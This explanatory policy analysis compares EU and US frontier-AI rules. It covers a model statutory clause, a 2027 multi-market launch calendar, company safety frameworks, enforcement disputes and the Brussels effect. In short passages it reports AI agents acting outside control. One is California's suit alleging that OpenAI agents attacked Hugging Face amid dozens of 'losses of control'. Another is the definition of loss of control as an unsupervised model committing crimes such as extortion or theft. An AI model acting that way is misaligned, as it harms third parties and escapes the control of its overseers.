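The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield mainly because of laws outside the scheme. A third country's secrecy law could undermine recognition of the EU code in the same way. The ruling also shows why companies need a second route to compliance, as they have in Tarsia.

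### American proposals that could split the common core

The American state laws overlap enough with the EU code to support a common core, but federal law may override them. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state laws for three years. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and it covered frontier safety, California could not enforce its requirement to publish a safety framework until 2030, and Illinois's first independent audits, due in 2028, might never take place.

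Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission can take interim measures by its own decision. A developer might therefore write one safety framework for both jurisdictions and still face very different consequences for the same failure. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

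A weaker alternative is the White House pledge that the heads of companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026 to keep their AI in check. The pledge has no legal force (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). If it became the only American rule, foreign regulators could no longer count on a public framework that a US authority could enforce.

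Federal law could also bring the two sides closer. CSIS reports that the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill, and one American law with a safety framework and risk assessments would be easier to match with the EU code than three state laws. However, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, so bills drafted for the previous Congress may not survive.

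Other countries can't settle this, but they can avoid depending on the outcome. A government that wants the public to see safety frameworks should require publication in its own law, even though California currently makes the same companies publish them.

### Planning for change in the law itself

Tarsia could handle most of these problems with one more section:

> **Section 13. Changes to the recognised code.** (1) The regulator must review section 12 every two years, and within three months of a revision of the code or the publication of a harmonised standard that replaces it. (2) The minister may substitute such a standard for the code by the procedure in section 12(1). (3) For six months after a substitution, a developer may follow either text. (4) The regulator may suspend recognition of all or part of the code if following it no longer gives adequate protection, if nobody is effectively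 checking compliance, or if the regulator cannot obtain the evidence it needs. It must give reasons and 90 days' notice, unless there is an urgent risk to safety. (5) If recognition ends for any other reason, including a court ruling, a developer that relied on it has six months to show that it meets sections 5 to 8 directly. (6) If EU law permits, a developer must tell the regulator within five days when the European Commission opens proceedings or orders measures concerning a recognised model.

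Subsection (5) belongs in the statute because a court that strikes down a minister's order would also strike down any transition period in it. The six months do not excuse unsafe conduct, and the regulator could still act against a dangerous model during that time.

If the regulator suspends recognition, the duties in sections 5 to 8 remain in force, and a company loses only one way of proving that it meets them. The regulator can also suspend recognition of a single measure. If the EU stopped requiring developers to assess harmful manipulation, for example, Tarsia could withdraw recognition for that risk and ask for a separate assessment, while still accepting the rest of the EU file.

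The listed grounds all concern safety or evidence. If a minister had a general power to suspend, they could threaten AI companies to gain an advantage in an unrelated trade dispute, and developers would have less reason to base their compliance work on the clause.

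## Running one compliance programme for several markets

A company that releases a model in 2027 has to satisfy the rules already in force, although governments may eventually accept each other's documents. It can meet most of those rules with one set of tests, one full safety framework and a short annex for each market. But a promise with little legal risk in one market can lead to a fine in another.

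### From a list of markets to a common core

The company first lists every place where it sells its models, trains them or uses them internally, because some duties don't depend on sales. It then lists each model, the computation used to train it and the laws that cover it. It has to update the list whenever further training adds computation, and again every January, because its duties under the American state laws depend on the previous year's revenue.

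A crosswalk shows which duties a company can cover with the same text. Where one law's requirement includes another's, the company writes its text to meet the broader one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU code, does this for two risks. Its section on cyberattacks covers models that help human hackers, as the EU code requires, and its highest tier describes attacks without human intervention, which are the ones the state laws address. Its definition of loss of control includes the American list of crimes committed by an unsupervised model (murder, assault, extortion and theft). The company can therefore use one assessment of each risk for both the American and EU rules.

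Where two laws require the same information for different readers, the company should write the full version first and then cut it down for the public version. A duty that exists in only one market goes into that market's annex. From January 2027, for example, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file. METR puts the penalty at $1,000 a day.

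A company without an existing programme can use the headings from METR's public-domain template (2025), which include risk identification, acceptance criteria, estimated timelines for reaching higher risk tiers, and the effectiveness of safeguards.

Every document also needs an owner, and the company can use the risk roles it already has under the EU code. The executive who owns a risk can sign off its assessment, and the assurance (internal audit) team can check that the filings match the evidence. A legal entity must answer to each regulator. OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what happens if that board objects to a model the American company wants to release.

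Finally, all the filings should draw on one store of evidence that covers both test results and incidents. Each test result should be recorded with the exact model version, date and method, and each claim in a filing should point to a result. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it alleged that the company had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as two definitions of an incident, and a company with a single log could provide that explanation quickly.

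### One launch in 2027

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code plans to release a model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois on Tuesday 15 June 2027. It approved the training run on 11 January, knowing that the model would exceed every threshold. It only needs to update the safety framework from its previous model.

| Date | Document or step | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Illinois disclosure statement and New York registration in place | State regulators |
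| 25 January | Notice that the model will pass the EU's computing threshold, due within two weeks of knowing | European Commission |
| 3 May | Outside evaluators get access, which leaves them over 20 business days | Evaluators |
| 28 May | Company approves the updated safety framework | Internal |
| 4 June | Full framework, due within five business days of approval | AI Office |
| 15 June | Model report, or an interim version | AI Office |
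| 15 June | Transparency report, machine-readable for Illinois | Public |
| 15 June | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content | Kept ready for authorities and business customers; the summary is public |
| 27 June | Redacted framework with reasons for the changes, due within 30 days | Public, for California and New York |
| 30 June | Summary of risks from internal use, if the company reports by calendar quarter | State regulators |
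| 6 July | Full model report, if the June version was interim | AI Office |
| 15 December | Model report update, unless an exception applies, and another outside evaluation | AI Office; evaluators |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework duty applies and the first audit year begins | Public; auditor |

Incident reports don't belong in this calendar because their deadlines depend on the incident. The duty to report begins before launch, since a model can cause harm during testing.

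The company should publish the redacted framework on 15 June rather than wait until the 27th. Otherwise, readers of the transparency report would learn how the model did under a framework they had not seen. The same public documents can also serve as the summaries that the EU code sometimes requires.

The hardest dates to keep are in May. If engineers retrain the model on 10 June to improve its coding, the outside evaluators will have tested an older version. OpenAI's framework allows lighter tests when the company updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed. A company needs to decide in advance which changes require a full assessment, because staff will be reluctant to raise the question five days before a launch.

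A delay in one market need not change the deadlines in others. If the company postponed the European launch to September, the EU model report would be postponed too, but the American transparency reports would still be due in June.

The American rule requires the company to keep records for the model's life plus five years, and the EU's requires ten years. Either period can end later, depending on when the company withdraws the model. The EU's period would end in 2037. The American period would end in 2035 if the company withdrew the model in 2030, but in 2039 if it withdrew the model in 2034. A company that kept all its records for only ten years would therefore destroy some of them too early.

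### What the leading companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for regulators. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic says its older Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

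OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before EU enforcement began, cites testing before release, published system cards and outside experts as evidence of the company's alignment with the code, but does not go through the code's measures one by one. The Frontier Governance Framework is more informative. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release. The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since the public document is only a summary.

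Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists this version alongside the final EU code and policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It also has columns for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for them. A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), covers safeguards and security.

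These companies already had precedents for most of what the code requires. For most measures in the code's third draft, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. They reviewed more than a dozen companies, however, so a measure could count towards that majority even if most of the companies had published nothing on it. They also warned against treating the comparison as a test of legal compliance.

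Since then, the final code has come out with fewer commitments, companies have signed it, and California has made published frameworks enforceable. Both the Oxford mapping and the Future of Life Institute's tables predate the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators. A government that wants to know how much of its draft law companies already follow should repeat the exercise with the current texts.

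### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Companies that signed the code generally described it as close to what they already did. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented signing as a way to reinforce measures the company had pioneered. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that flexible standards could support innovation if the EU implemented them thoughtfully.

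In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis. CSIS points out that the final code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, while the Act doesn't. But a company that thinks a measure exceeds the Act can propose another way to comply.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign leaves Meta without an agreed way to prove compliance. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Meta signed the separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, so it does not object to EU codes in general.

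xAI signed the safety chapter and said that it supported AI safety. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright chapter an overreach. This fits its later conduct in the United States. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that makes companies disclose information about their training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

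For governments, xAI's partial signature suggests that a common core limited to safety may attract more companies than one that also includes copyright.

### Promises that can lead to fines

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its published framework, and OpenAI has become the main test case. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the claim.

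In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for three releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) don't mention the risk tiers in OpenAI's new framework. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

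The allegation about missing tiers is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and did not clearly promise to publish one for every model. Loss of control is a more serious problem for the company. OpenAI's framework lists it among the risks the company currently assesses, and California requires a public summary of the assessments that a framework calls for. So if OpenAI assessed the risk for these models, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess the risk, it may have broken its own framework.

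Lawyers at other companies will probably conclude that they should promise less. A company can avoid breaking its word by writing "we may consult outside experts" instead of promising two outside evaluations per model. Keeping a separate voluntary policy has a similar effect, because the company can put its more ambitious goals in the document that regulators don't enforce. Anthropic argues, however, that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments as competition intensifies.

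Moving promises into a voluntary policy does not remove the legal risk. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and failed to follow its internal policies. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. For a single defendant, 400 violations would cost $1 million, the same as the largest fine for one breach of a framework.

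Developers still have an incentive to say little, because it is hard to accuse a developer of breaking assurances it never gave. A developer can protect itself without being vague by listing every promise it makes in its public framework, along with who is responsible for each one and what evidence would show it was kept. The assurance team checks the list before each release. If a promise no longer makes sense, the developer changes the framework openly and gives its reasons, as California allows.

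### Confidential files and public reports

Because the EU model report is mostly confidential and the American reports are public, a company may have different teams write them. One team might then tell the AI Office that a biological test was inconclusive while the other tells the public that the model passed. California forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the discrepancy could be a violation even if both teams acted in good faith.

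OpenAI reduces this danger by treating the EU model report and the American transparency report as the same kind of record, and by publishing details in its system cards. The public version can still leave out sensitive material, but the company should record a reason for each omission. California requires companies to describe the nature of their redactions and justify them, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

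The company should also assume that people outside the AI Office may read the EU file. EU confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive it, but they don't necessarily stop an American court or prosecutor from demanding the company's own copy. California has already served OpenAI with subpoenas, and the state complains that OpenAI responded with public material and redacted messages.

### When the strictest rule does not fit everywhere

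A company that applies the strictest version of every rule will sometimes break another rule. For example, keeping every record for the longest period any market requires would be a mistake, because test logs may contain conversations with real users, and EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Usually the company can keep the test results and remove the names.

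An exemption in one market may not apply in another. For example, the EU code makes an exception for a model that a stronger one is about to replace, but California does not. A company that substantially modifies a model must publish a new transparency report there, even if a replacement is three weeks away. The compliance programme therefore needs to record the market where each exemption applies.

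Companies cannot resolve some conflicts between governments' requirements by redrafting their compliance documents. If one government classifies a test result and another demands it, the company has to either tell both governments about the conflict and ask for a secure way to share the evidence, or postpone the release in one market.

### Products withheld from one market

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times and blamed regulation. In the best-documented cases, the laws involved were about privacy and competition rather than frontier safety.

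Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU. In June the Irish data protection authority confirmed that the planned EU launch had been delayed because Google had not given it enough information about privacy, including an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after answering the regulator's questions and making changes.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was the use of Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same, which suggests that the company was more worried about how EU regulators would interpret the law than about what it said. That September, Meta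 released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models but let them use the text models.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The features came to Macs in the EU that autumn but to iPhones only the following spring. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so the timing fits Apple's explanation, though it does not prove that the law required a delay. The Commission publicly questioned Apple's reasoning.

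All three decisions came before the EU code existed, so they are not evidence that the code delays models. A company could still blame the code for a delay in future. If one does, officials can ask which provision caused the problem, whether the company released the product in countries with similar laws, and whether competitors launched on time. Sometimes the obstacle is in the developer's home country. Changing European rules, for example, would not have lifted the American export order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

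### Does the EU set worldwide practice?

If companies apply EU rules everywhere, a country that copies the code is asking them for little more than they already do. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this spread of rules through global markets the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
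- Its regulators have the capacity to enforce the rules.
- Its rules are strict.
- The people or goods that the rules protect cannot easily move elsewhere.
- Companies find it cheaper to use one standard worldwide than to make different versions.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU is a large market, and a company can't escape its rules by moving its head office, because the rules apply to any model sold there. Regulatory capacity is less certain while the AI Office has so few safety staff. Whether the last condition holds depends on the duty. A company trains and tests one model for the world, so a change to its training reaches everybody. But the company can easily send a report only to Brussels, or switch on a filter only for European users.

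Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act, and expected the strongest de facto effect among large American companies with "high-risk" systems. Their argument about the cost of separate versions applies well to general-purpose models, but they wrote before the code existed and before the Act had its current rules for such models.

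CSIS accepts that the EU may have had some influence, but argues that the American and European texts look alike because they developed together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came before the EU settled its rules for general-purpose AI models, and most of the state bills use the order's computing threshold as their reference point. Many of the same people then worked on both sides. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and later chaired one of the EU code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

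The same companies lobbied both sets of legislators, and some of the same civil society groups took part. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, contributed to all four of the code's working groups and says the final text reflects most of its recommendations.

Shared experts could have carried ideas across the Atlantic, but their involvement doesn't show which way the ideas travelled. CSIS also mainly explains why laws resemble each other, while the de facto Brussels effect concerns what companies do. Both accounts could be right, because companies may have helped write rules based on their own practice and then adopted worldwide the few requirements that were new to them.

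The best evidence would therefore come from measures that are in the EU code but not in American law, and that companies were not already taking. Harmful manipulation is a good candidate, since none of the three state laws covers it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators a year later. Google DeepMind added its manipulation level two months after the EU published the code. Anthropic did not mention the risk when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but included it in a description of the framework in July 2026.

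That timing suggests EU influence, though OpenAI still calls its approach to the risk "exploratory". The EU seems to have changed which risks companies list, but it is less clear whether it has changed how they test their models.

Anthropic's decision to mark Claude's output is stronger evidence of a change in a product. The company signed the EU's code on AI-generated content and now adds machine-readable marks for users worldwide. California also passed a law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, also starting on 2 August 2026, so that law may also have prompted the marks on images. It doesn't cover text, so the worldwide text watermark is a clearer sign of EU influence.

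Nearly half the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to a broader survey in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This finding is harder to interpret, because citing a law takes little effort and a company may do it to reassure customers without changing a product.

Researchers could learn more by checking whether developers run the EU's manipulation tests on models that they never offer in Europe, and whether companies with no European customers adopt the same tests. Drafts of the American laws, and the submissions that informed them, would show where particular wording came from. The clearest evidence would come if the EU removed manipulation from the list of risks that companies must assess. If companies then stopped testing for it everywhere, the EU rule was probably why they had started.
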